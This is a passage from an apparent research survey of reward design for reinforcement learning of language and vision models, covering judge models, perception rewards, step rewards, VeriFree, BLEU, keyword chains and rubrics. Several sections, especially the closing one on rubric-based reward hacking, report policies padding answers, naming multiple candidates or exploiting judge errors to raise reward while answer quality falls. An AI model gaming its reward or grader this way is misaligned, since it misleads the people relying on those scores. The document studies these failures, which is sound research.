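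Ranking also did better than the rubric, but the comparison isn't quite even because the ranking judge is given the reference answer, while the rubric judge is given only the question and the response. Having the reference answer makes it easier to spot reasoning that was leading to a different answer.

None of these rewards needs new labels for the questions, but each needs a second model running throughout training. The rubric takes one judgment per rollout, or eight per question, while the ranking takes one per question. The gpt-oss judge also reads only text, so it can't check a response's claim that a bar in a chart reaches 40.

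Yu and colleagues tried two remedies for reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on. The first was to fine-tune the model on examples from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They tested this on eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to 0. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

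The other remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward. Measuring causal importance takes extra computation to see what the policy would answer at ten points in its reasoning, but needs no labels or outside judge. Measuring sufficiency requires calls to a verifier model. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with answer rewards alone. These rewards are therefore useful mainly to people who want to read and check the reasoning.

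### Rewarding what the model saw

Wrong reasoning about an image often starts with a misreading, which a text-only judge can't catch. Two teams used a model that can't see the image to test for misreadings. The policy describes the image, and the other model tries to answer the question from the description. If it succeeds, the description must have contained the information needed to answer.

Xia and colleagues require the policy to write a description of the image, then its reasoning, then the answer. They use the policy's own language component to test whether the description is useful, so the method needs no separate judge and no labels beyond the gold answers. A useful description adds 0.1 to the reward. The trained model scored 69.4 on MathVista and 66.5 on MMStar, both visual reasoning tests, compared with 61.8 and 54.3 for ordinary GRPO.

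Most of the benefit seems to come from requiring the description, with less from rewarding it. In smaller runs trained on one dataset, the MMStar score rose from 54.2 to 60.4 when the policy had to describe the image, and to 62.9 when it was also rewarded for doing so. The other three benchmarks showed the same pattern.

The method was also sensitive to the KL penalty. With a low, constant penalty, the policy moved a short piece of reasoning into the description and left the reasoning section empty. Its MathVista score fell to 60.7, below the untrained model's 61.5. Lowering the penalty gradually during training prevented this and raised the score to 64.6.

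Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, have the policy alternate between passages that report what is in the image and passages that reason about it. Their blindfolded reader is a separate model with 14 billion parameters. As well as adding its verdict to the reward, they use it to decide which tokens to blame when the final answer is wrong:

description sufficient: advantage of the description tokens = A + protection weight × |A|

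description insufficient: advantage of the description tokens = A − punishment weight × |A|

If a failed response has an advantage of −0.6 and both weights are 0.5, its description tokens get −0.3 when the description was good and −0.9 when it was bad. The reasoning tokens get −0.6 either way, as every token would under ordinary GRPO.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. V*, InfoVQA and HRBench test the reading of fine visual detail, while MMMU and MathVista depend more on reasoning.

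| Training | V* | InfoVQA | HRBench | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 80.7 | 69.2 | 54.3 | 68.2 |
| Answer reward only | 79.7 | 82.3 | 70.1 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| Answer and perception rewards | 83.1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 54.6 | 74.1 |
| The same, with blame assigned by token | 86.6 | 87.0 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 73.8 |

The answer reward alone accounts for 8.3 of the 15.2 points gained on V*, so rewarding answers can improve a model's perception. On InfoVQA and HRBench, most of the gain came from the perception reward and the assignment of blame, but neither helped on the two reasoning tests.

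Wang and colleagues compared the blindfolded test's verdicts on 979 descriptions with the majority view of three people, and the two agreed 86.3% of the time. The test rejected 14% of the descriptions that people had judged sufficient and accepted 13% of those they had judged insufficient, so it erred at nearly the same rate in both directions. The paper stresses that the test errs on the side of caution, because it wrongly rejected 90 descriptions and wrongly accepted only 44, but those counts differ mainly because people had judged far more descriptions sufficient than insufficient. Wrong acceptances are also the errors that a policy can learn to exploit, as the work on mathematics checkers showed. Guessing probably causes some of them, since a blindfolded reader that guesses among four options will pass an empty description one time in four.

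### Labels for the steps themselves

If a dataset contains correct intermediate results, a fixed rule can score the steps without a judge, but those labels are hard to get. *R1-VL* (2025) was an early attempt at step-wise rewards for visual reasoning, but Xia and colleagues point out that it relies on labeled reasoning for a round of supervised fine-tuning. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 on MathVista, lower than Xia and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, though the two also differ in other ways.

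Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artemis*, replace sentences with a list of labeled boxes, which the policy writes before its answer. The checker pairs these boxes with gold boxes and adds up the weights of the objects found:

step reward = sum of the weights of all objects matched with IoU ≥ 0.8 and label similarity ≥ 0.9

The target object has a weight of 0.8, and the other labeled objects share the remaining 0.2. If the target is a tiger in a scene with an elephant, a zebra and a giraffe, boxing the tiger during the reasoning earns 0.8 and boxing each of the other animals earns 0.067. This requires boxes for the other objects as well as the target. COCO already has them, but for most other image collections someone would have to draw them.

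The step reward barely improved results on the kinds of task used in training. Accuracy on RefCOCOg rose from 87.1 to 87.3, and the COCO detection score rose from 30.7 to 31.0. The improvement was larger on MATHGLANCE, a test of reading mathematical diagrams, where the score rose from 43.7 to 49.3 although the model had trained only on photographs. The answer reward was apparently enough to teach the familiar tasks, and scoring the steps helped the model apply the skill to new ones.

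Like some of the detection rewards, the formula does not penalize false boxes. Sun and colleagues noticed that the policy tended to list many candidates, and they set strict thresholds. With these thresholds, a poor box earns no reward but still incurs no penalty.

*Artemis* adds its step reward to the answer reward, so a response can earn one without the other. Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *MedVision*, multiply them instead. Their model measures angles, distances and tumors in medical images by first locating landmarks and then calculating. Each step and the final answer earn exp(−error), which is 1 for a perfect result, and the total is:

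r = format reward + (average step reward × answer reward)

One response might place its landmarks badly but get the right angle by luck, earning a step reward of 0.5 and an answer reward of 1. Another might place them more carefully but get a slightly wrong angle, earning a step reward of 0.75 and an answer reward of 0.7. Adding the two rewards ranks the lucky response higher, 1.50 to 1.45, while multiplying them ranks the careful one higher, 0.525 to 0.50.

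Whether the rewards were multiplied or added mattered only for angles, where the average relative error was 41.9% with multiplication and 48.1% with addition. The corresponding figures were 26.7% and 26.9% for tumor size, and 6.6% and 6.7% for distances. One reason may be that the step rewards hardly varied. After training, a typical landmark in the angle and distance tasks was off by 1.6% of the image's diagonal, which gives a reward of exp(−0.016) = 0.98. Angles differ because one of their scored steps is the calculation of the angle itself, where errors are much larger. Since both versions reward the steps, the comparison doesn't measure how much step rewards help.

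The labels took little new work because specialists had already marked the landmarks for other purposes, and Yao and colleagues derived the tumor measurements automatically from existing outlines. When they had a program do the arithmetic, the calculation errors disappeared, but the average error for angles fell only from 52.1% to 47.4%, because a small mistake in placing a landmark can change an angle a great deal. For this task, checking the calculation matters less than teaching the model to find the right points.

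## Short answers that can be right in several ways (2025 and 2026)

Each angle or distance in *MedVision* has one correct value, but there are often several correct names for the same diagnosis. If the gold label is "myocardial infarction", exact match rejects "heart attack", and algebra software can't show that the two terms mean the same thing. Correct answers can also differ in more than wording, as when a model has to point at a cup and may choose any pixel on it.

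Rules can check fewer questions outside mathematics. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that 60.3% of their mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify, compared with 45.4% of their questions from many subjects.

### A model that compares two answers

The most direct replacement for string matching is a language model that reads the question, the gold answer and the policy's answer, and outputs yes or no. This comparison of two short texts is usually easier than solving the question or judging a response without a reference.

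Su and colleagues tested this on ExamQA, which has 638,000 Chinese college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and civil engineering. The questions were multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write the answer. The judge was either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or a 7B model trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. The reward was either the judge's verdict (0 or 1) or the probability it gave to "yes". The rule-based baseline accepted any response that contained the gold answer.

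The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 15.0% before training and 23.1% after SFT on the gold answers. The table shows its accuracy after reinforcement learning with three algorithms on 30,000 questions.

| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| 72B judge, yes or no | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 72B judge, probability | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| 7B judge, yes or no | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
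| 7B judge, probability | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

The judges beat the rule every time, by 1.8 to 7.0 points. Using probabilities helped with two of the algorithms but not with REINFORCE++. The gap between judge and rule widened as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. The score with the 7B judge rose from 30.8 to 35.0, while the score with the rule fell from 26.2 to 16.9. The policy may have learned to satisfy the rule by naming several candidates, but the published results don't include a test of this.

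A weakness of the experiment is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test, so a policy that learned to write answers this model wrongly accepts would get a higher test score too. Su and colleagues report that the model's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is reassuring, but two language models can make the same mistakes, and the comparison included no human graders.

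In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller judge, general-verifier, which is the 1.5B model that Huang and colleagues combined with Math-Verify. (This is a different team from the one behind *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*.) The judge writes out some reasoning before its verdict. To train policies with it, the team collected about 230,000 short-answer questions from the web in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects. For one question, the gold answer is 4.9 J and the policy answers 4.9 N·m. A joule is a newton-meter, so the answer is correct, but the rule-based checker rejects it.

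Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash marked correct, a checker based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2%, while general-verifier accepted 78.7%. The comparison favors general-verifier because it had learned from Gemini's verdicts. It also leaves out every answer that Gemini marked wrong, so it can't show how often either checker accepts a wrong answer.

The effect on training was much smaller. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 51.6 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. After 120 training steps, it scored 58.1 with the rule and 60.1 with the judge. On the three other measures, the judge's lead was between 0.4 and 1.5 points. The rule missed more than three quarters of the correct answers, but training with it still produced about three quarters of the judge's gain on MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that a policy can learn to phrase its answers in a form the rule accepts, as Egashira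 and colleagues observed with sums. Another is that phrasing hardly matters on a multiple-choice test. The runs were also short, and scores with the rule had leveled off by about step 60, so the gap might have grown with further training.

Ma and colleagues also deduct up to half a point when an accepted answer differs in length from the gold answer. This discourages the policy from padding its answers to sway the judge, but a correct answer written as a full sentence can lose half its reward.

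### Scoring the reference instead of the answer

A second approach needs no judge. In *VeriFree*, the method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose, the policy writes its reasoning, and the software then replaces its answer with the gold answer. The reward is the probability that the policy would have written the gold answer at that point:

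r = π(y\* | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning and y\* is the gold answer. The training objective is the average of this reward over the reasoning that the policy might write:

J = E_z [π(y\* | x, z)]

If y\* is the only correct string, this equals the expected reward from exact match. Exact match gives 1 to y\* and 0 to every other answer y, so its average over all the answers the policy could give after the reasoning z is:

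Σ_y π(y | x, z) × 1[y = y\*] = π(y\* | x, z)

Suppose the policy would give the gold answer 70% of the time after a certain piece of reasoning. Exact match rewards that reasoning with 1 or 0, depending on which answer the policy samples, while *VeriFree* always rewards it with 0.7. The average reward is the same, but sampling the answer no longer adds noise to the update. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance can't be higher than with exact match.

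The update has two parts:

π(y\* | x, z) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y\* | x, z)]

The first part makes reasoning more likely when it leads to the gold answer, and the researchers subtract the average reward of the other rollouts from its weight. The second trains the policy to write the gold answer after that reasoning, much as SFT would, but with less weight when the reasoning leads to a different answer. If the reasoning concludes that 7 apples remain and the gold answer is 6, the weight is close to 0. An earlier method, JEPO, gives the second part full weight after any reasoning, so it trains the policy to write 6 anyway. When Zhou and colleagues ran JEPO on questions from the web, the reasoning shrank until the output was almost only the answer.

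The main experiments used the roughly 61,000 *General-Reasoner* questions left after removing poor ones and those with answers of seven or more tokens. The baseline used the same questions with general-verifier as the judge.

| Test and size of the Qwen3 model | Untrained | Judge | *VeriFree* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
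| SuperGPQA, 1.7B | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| SuperGPQA, 4B | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| SuperGPQA, 8B | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, 1.7B | 17.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, 4B | 24.7 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 38.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

The two methods perform about equally well. *VeriFree* leads by around a point on the larger tests at 4B and 8B, and the judge leads on GPQA Diamond for the two smaller models. *VeriFree* takes less compute and memory, because it needs only one extra pass through the policy and no second model. But all three tests are multiple-choice, so they don't measure how well either method teaches a model to answer in its own words.

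A further experiment tests the theory on mathematics, where rules work well. After training on 12,000 problems, Qwen3-4B scored similarly on MATH-500 with *VeriFree* (84.6) and with rule-based rewards (83.8), as the equality would predict.

*RLPR* (2025) belongs to the same family. According to Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, it also uses no verifier, and its reward is the policy's own token probabilities for the reference answer.

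### When the reference is one right answer among several

The equality with exact match still holds when answers other than the gold label are also correct, but exact match is then the wrong target. The table compares two responses to a question whose gold answer is "myocardial infarction". It gives the probability of each answer after each response's reasoning, and the resulting rewards.

| | "Myocardial infarction" | "Heart attack" | Wrong diagnosis | Perfect judge, on average | *VeriFree* |
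|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Response A's reasoning leads to a correct diagnosis far more often, but *VeriFree* prefers B because B favors the gold wording.

This problem should shrink during training when the correct answers are synonyms. The second part of the update trains the policy to use the gold wording, and once it nearly always does, the reward is again close to the probability of being right. When the correct answers differ in substance, this training does more harm than the original problem. For example, if two treatments are equally good and the label names only one, the policy learns to stop recommending the other.

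Zhou and colleagues took a set of mathematics problems and added other forms of each gold answer that were equivalent under Math-Verify, such as 1.6 for 8/5. Training on the extended set improved the results slightly, which suggests that one form of the answer is usually enough. The experiment didn't include questions whose correct answers have different meanings.

### Questions with several parts

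An exam question may ask for several things, such as a cell's voltage, the direction of the current and the effect of adding salt. If a question has four parts and a policy gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right in only 6% of its attempts. With an all-or-nothing reward, about 60% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success and so provide no training signal for GRPO.

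*StructVRM* uses a judge that returns a list of verdicts for each part, with one 0 or 1 for every blank. The reward is the average over the k parts:

r = (1/k) × Σ_j mean(s_j)

Here s_j is the list for part j. The paper also gives a second formula, which averages over all blanks. If one part has three blanks, all correct, and another has a single blank, which is wrong, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second formula gives 0.75. The second formula lets a part with many easy blanks outweigh a hard part with one.

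The team trained the judge on more than 200,000 examples with verdicts from a language model. The judge agreed with human experts on 96.83% of a separate set of examples. For multiple-choice questions, the team kept an exact-match rule.

The team tested the trained model on STEM-Bench, its own collection of difficult science and mathematics questions. The full system scored 79.23, compared with 76.66 without the structured judge and 75.47 without any reinforcement learning. Of the 2.57 points the judge added, 2.10 came from free-form questions, the kind it was meant to help with. On 12 public benchmarks, the full system's lead over the team's baseline ranged from 0 to 5.3 points.

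These results support using the judge but don't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the judge also accepts equivalent answers that a rule would reject, and the team doesn't compare its averaged reward with an all-or-nothing reward from the same judge. The finding in *Reason-RFT* that credit for fragments can hurt may not apply here, because a correct answer to one part of an exam question is worth something by itself.

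### Accepting any point on the target

A program can sometimes check an answer without comparing it with a particular correct one. *PointRL* (Su, Cao and colleagues, August 2026) applies this idea to pointing. A robot or a program that operates a computer screen needs a coordinate, and any coordinate on the right object will do.

The checker therefore stores the whole region that counts as correct, which comes from existing boxes and outlines. A point inside the region scores 1. A point outside it at a distance of d pixels scores

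min(exp(−d² / 2σ²), cap)

where σ is 40 pixels for most tasks and the cap is 0.70 for carefully outlined regions and lower for rougher ones. A point 10 pixels outside an outlined cup would score 0.97 without the cap and gets 0.70 with it. At 40 pixels the score is 0.61, and at 80 it is 0.14. The cap keeps a clear difference between a hit and a near miss, while the gradual decline still tells the policy which of two misses is closer.

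If the instruction is to point to several objects, the checker pairs points with objects using the Hungarian algorithm and adds penalties for missing, surplus and duplicate points. With four cups, three perfect points get a reward of about 0.61, and four perfect points plus a stray one get about 0.82, although the benchmark counts both answers as wrong.

The researchers built 1,647 training examples and tested the models on PointArena, which has 982 questions.

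| Accuracy on PointArena | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, overall | 25.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, overall | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| 4B, pointing at every matching object | 47.4 | 60.7 |
| 4B, questions that need reasoning | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| 4B, spatial relations | 69.2 | 71.3 |

The 4B model scored 60.2 when rewarded for location alone, and 62.4 when the reward also included a term for covering all the targets. The trained model also improved on tests outside its training data, for example from 66.4 to 73.4 on BLINK, a test of visual perception.

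The gains are large for so few examples, though each score comes from a single training run. Su and colleagues compare their full method only with untrained models and with partial versions of their reward. They didn't train a model with one gold point per object, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from accepting every valid point.

*PointRL* is relevant to the claim in *StructVRM* that answer-based rewards are "inherently limited to tasks with fully deterministic outputs". If the task is to point to a cup, thousands of pixels may be correct, and a fixed rule can score every one. The rule requires a definite test of correctness, but many different outputs can pass that test.

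### Checking counterexamples

A false mathematical statement can also have several correct counterexamples. For example, 4, 8 and 16 each disprove the statement "every number divisible by 4 is divisible by 12".

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues built 4,707 such problems, which they published that October. They took theorems from undergraduate algebra and real analysis, removed one condition from each, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a separate Python checker for each resulting false statement. The checker tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

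Because a language model wrote the checkers, one of the researchers reviewed 177 of the checkers' decisions. The checkers had accepted 101 counterexamples, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid, for an overall accuracy of 97.7%. The sample is small and the review relies on one person's judgment, but the answers came from trained policies, where an exploitable flaw would show up.

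The team first trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on counterexamples and then with GRPO, using one of two rewards. The partial-credit reward also gives credit for meeting the remaining conditions and for correct formatting. Under both rewards, the policy can answer "none" to indicate that no counterexample exists. The table applies the printed formulas to the statement about 4 and 12.

| Answer | Partial-credit reward | Outcome-only reward |
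|---|---|---|
| 8 (valid) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 24 (divisible by both) | 0.35 | 0 |
| 5 (divisible by neither) | 0.75 | 1 |
| None | −0.20 | 0 |

As printed, the outcome-only reward gives full marks to the answer 5, which is not a counterexample because it isn't divisible by 4. The test of the trained models is stricter because it requires every condition to hold.

The researchers also gave the models 347 true theorems, for which the right response is "none" or "true". The table shows the percentage correct in one set of runs.

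| Training | Counterexamples found | True theorems recognized, training prompt | True theorems recognized, true-or-false prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 27 | 36 |
| SFT | 35 | 0 | 21 |
| SFT, then RL with partial credit | 50 | 34 | 73 |
| SFT, then RL with outcome only | 50 | 65 | 84 |

SFT taught the model to produce a counterexample to every statement. Reinforcement learning largely corrected this, and models trained with either reward were equally good at finding counterexamples. With the training prompt, models trained with the outcome-only reward were much better at recognizing true theorems, by an average of 33 points over four runs. With the true-or-false prompt, their lead averaged only 4 points and varied widely.

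Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit, which makes a failed attempt worth more than "none". That is plausible, but their partial-credit reward also subtracts 0.30 for answering "none", and the outcome-only reward doesn't. The penalty alone could have made the policy abstain less. A run with partial credit and no penalty would separate the two explanations.

### What a single reference can still do

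A gold label works well for answers that have one meaning and many wordings, such as a diagnosis, a chemical name or a physical quantity with its unit. A judge can recognize the other wordings, and *VeriFree* can train the policy to use the label's wording. Most of the evidence for this comes from very short answers. Jiang and colleagues point out that the experiments with model judges, *VeriFree* and *RLPR* used answers of about ten words or fewer. The mathematics references in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* are longer, with averages of 34 to 54 words, and the 7B judge still did better than the rule (63.0 versus 58.5 with RLOO). But those references often include working alongside the answer, so the judge may have had only a short result to compare.

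Even if a judge's error rates stay the same, more of the answers it rewards will be wrong when the questions are harder. Suppose a judge rejects 3% of correct answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones, roughly the overall error rate reported for *StructVRM*. If half of the policy's answers are correct, only 3% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If a tenth are correct, the judge accepts 9.7 correct answers and 2.7 wrong ones out of every 100, so 22% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Small judges can be much less accurate. At the error rates that Tao and colleagues measured for general-verifier on hard-to-check mathematics answers, more than half of the rewarded answers would be wrong if a tenth of the policy's answers were correct. A policy can also learn to trigger a judge's errors, as happened with the fine-tuned mathematics verifier.

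When correct answers differ in substance, a program that tests for the required property is the better choice if someone can write one. The program may still need stored data, such as the outline of a cup, and its errors can be as rare as a good judge model's. A question with two acceptable treatments has no such test, but a developer can store both as gold labels and have the judge model accept either. This works only if experts can list all the acceptable answers in advance. That may not be possible for a disputed legal conclusion, where a judge model given one court's reasoning as its reference would reject a well-argued answer for the other side.

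## Long and open-ended outputs (2025 and 2026)

Although an expert can list two acceptable treatments, nobody can list every acceptable caption, essay or piece of advice. Suppose a request has k equally good answers and the dataset stores one of them. Under exact match, a policy that spreads its answers evenly over all k gets an average reward of 1/k, or 0.1 when there are ten good answers. A policy that always gives the stored answer gets 1, even though a reader would be equally happy with either policy's answers.

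Under GRPO, the varied policy loses its variety. If one of its eight rollouts happens to match the stored answer, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven, which are just as good, get −0.38 each. Training therefore rewards copying the annotator's choice. An essay question has so many good answers that no rollout ever matches the stored one, so every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing.

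Partial credit for shared words restores a signal, but it can favor the wrong answer. If the gold caption is "the man is not holding the cup", the false caption "the man is holding the cup" gets an F1 of 0.92, because all six of its words are among the gold caption's seven (precision 1, recall 6/7). The true caption "no cup in his hand" shares only the word "cup" (precision 1/5, recall 1/7) and gets an F1 of 0.17, so GRPO would reinforce the false caption.

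### BLEU does better than it should

BLEU, the translation score that Ranzato and colleagues used as a reward in 2015, also counts shared wording and has much the same weakness. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) still tried it as a reward for following general instructions.

They first tested how well BLEU predicts human preferences on about 900 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. Strong language models wrote the reference answers. With five references, BLEU matched the users' choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two reward models trained on human preferences and 65.1% for always picking the longer response. BLEU's accuracy depended on the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, which is worse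 than picking the longer response.

They then trained three models with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's BLEU was lowest, most of which were writing tasks. The references came from an existing dataset, and people had written a little under half of those in the pool. The table gives the average over four benchmarks, all graded by a language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
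|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| RL, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| RL, preference-trained reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| RL, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward gave Qwen2.5-7B about 90% of the gain it got from the reward model, and the 3B model about 60%. Llama, which had already had a round of SFT, did best with more SFT. Random rewards produced little or no gain, so the improvement from BLEU isn't a repeat of the odd results on MATH-500.

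BLEU probably succeeds because GRPO only needs a reward that ranks eight rollouts roughly correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and in English. The better response shares the figure 6.1 and the language headings with the reference and scores 0.18, while a response with wrong figures scores 0.10. Both scores are low, and neither response is close to a copy of the reference. BLEU will often fail to detect a missing "not" in a long response, because the omission affects only a few of many word sequences, but it can still distinguish a response that covers the right facts in the right format from one that doesn't.

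Chang and colleagues also had two people compare 120 pairs of responses from the 7B models. One annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as the response from the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator strictly preferred the reward-model-trained model's response in 47.5% of cases and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's. Both annotators were co-authors, though they had no part in setting up the task.

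BLEU did worse in a later comparison by Jiang and colleagues, who used randomly chosen prompts, different references and a newer reward model. It trailed the reward model by 5.0 points on a 3B model and by 5.7 on a 7B model. BLEU's performance may depend on selecting hard prompts, which Chang and colleagues had found to work best.

### A chain of checkable elements

Jiang and colleagues keep the reference answer but check outputs against only selected parts of it. Before training, GPT-4o-mini identifies the key points of each reference answer and picks out short keywords for each point, about 15% of the text in all. It also writes small Python functions that test style, such as length and formatting, and gives each one a weight. During training, rules rather than a judge model compute a content score and a style score, and the reward is their average.

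For each key point, the content score compares the sequence of keywords in the response with the sequence in the reference:

score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer sequence

Suppose the reference explains how to treat a burn, and the keywords for one key point are "cool water", "20 minutes" and "no ice". A response with all three in that order scores 1. One that leaves out "no ice" scores 2/3. One that repeats all three twice scores 3/6 = 0.5, so repetition lowers the score. But a response that says "don't use ice" instead of "no ice" also scores 2/3, because the rule matches words rather than meaning. Using three references and taking the best match for each key point reduces this problem slightly.

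The table shows the average over five benchmarks of open-ended requests. All the reinforcement learning runs used 10,000 prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RL, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| RL, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| RL, probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| RL, rubric with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
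| RL, preference-trained reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RL, reward chain | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The reward chain beat the preference-trained model by 2.3 and 2.5 points and took less than 1% longer to run than a random reward. Jiang and colleagues also claim that it substantially outperforms SFT on ten times as much data, but that lead is only 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. SFT is therefore still a strong alternative where good references exist.

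Checking the order of the keywords was essential. When the content score was only the share of keywords present, the policy learned to write very long responses that covered as many as possible, and the 3B model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content score. The choice of keywords mattered less, as the average was still 27.0 with randomly chosen words whose order was checked.

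### Setting an exam on the caption

*CapRL* (2025) scores captions using stored multiple-choice questions about each image instead of a reference caption. A reader that can't see the image, like the one Xia and colleagues used, answers the questions from the policy's caption, and the reward is the share of its answers that exactly match the gold letters. If a question asks what the man has in his hand, the caption "no cup in his hand" leads the reader to the right option, and "the man is holding the cup" leads it to the wrong one. Word overlap ranks these two captions the other way round.

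The final comparison is still an exact match, and a model is used only as a reader. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video and avoids judges that grade captions directly because their length biases can push the policy toward captions that are too wordy or too brief. The exam can still miss errors, since the policy can invent a dog without losing reward if no question mentions one.

### Rubrics

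Advice is harder to examine this way, because its quality depends on what it recommends and how it explains it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The addition is the only step that follows a fixed rule.

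One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis. The formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq to be safe. The table applies their training weights to two invented responses. Response A gives the right dose with a short explanation, and response B explains everything but gets the dose wrong.

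| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Discusses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
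| Reward | | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The response with the wrong dose wins, because a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for the one that matters most.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

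| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, judge gives a grade | 23.9 |
| RL, judge gives a grade after reading a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0 |
| RL, rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9 |
| RL, rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses a grade based on a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. Access to the reference added 7.8 points to a plain grade and 3.9 to a rubric. The results thus still depend much on the stored answer, which is the source of the criteria. In a separate test, the score was 37.2 with or without the pitfall criteria.

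### Higher scores, worse answers

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well in both. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, investigated this risk in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models then checked the verdicts.

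With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the reward according to the three stronger models leveled off. Early in the medical run, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited to the policy, and by the end they rejected 65%. In science the share rose from 63% to 75%. GPT-4o-mini typically erred by crediting a two-part criterion when only half of it was met, or by accepting a mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. A better judge therefore removes most of this problem, but costs more per verdict.

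The better judge didn't remove the other problem, the rubric itself. In the medical run with that judge, the three strong models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

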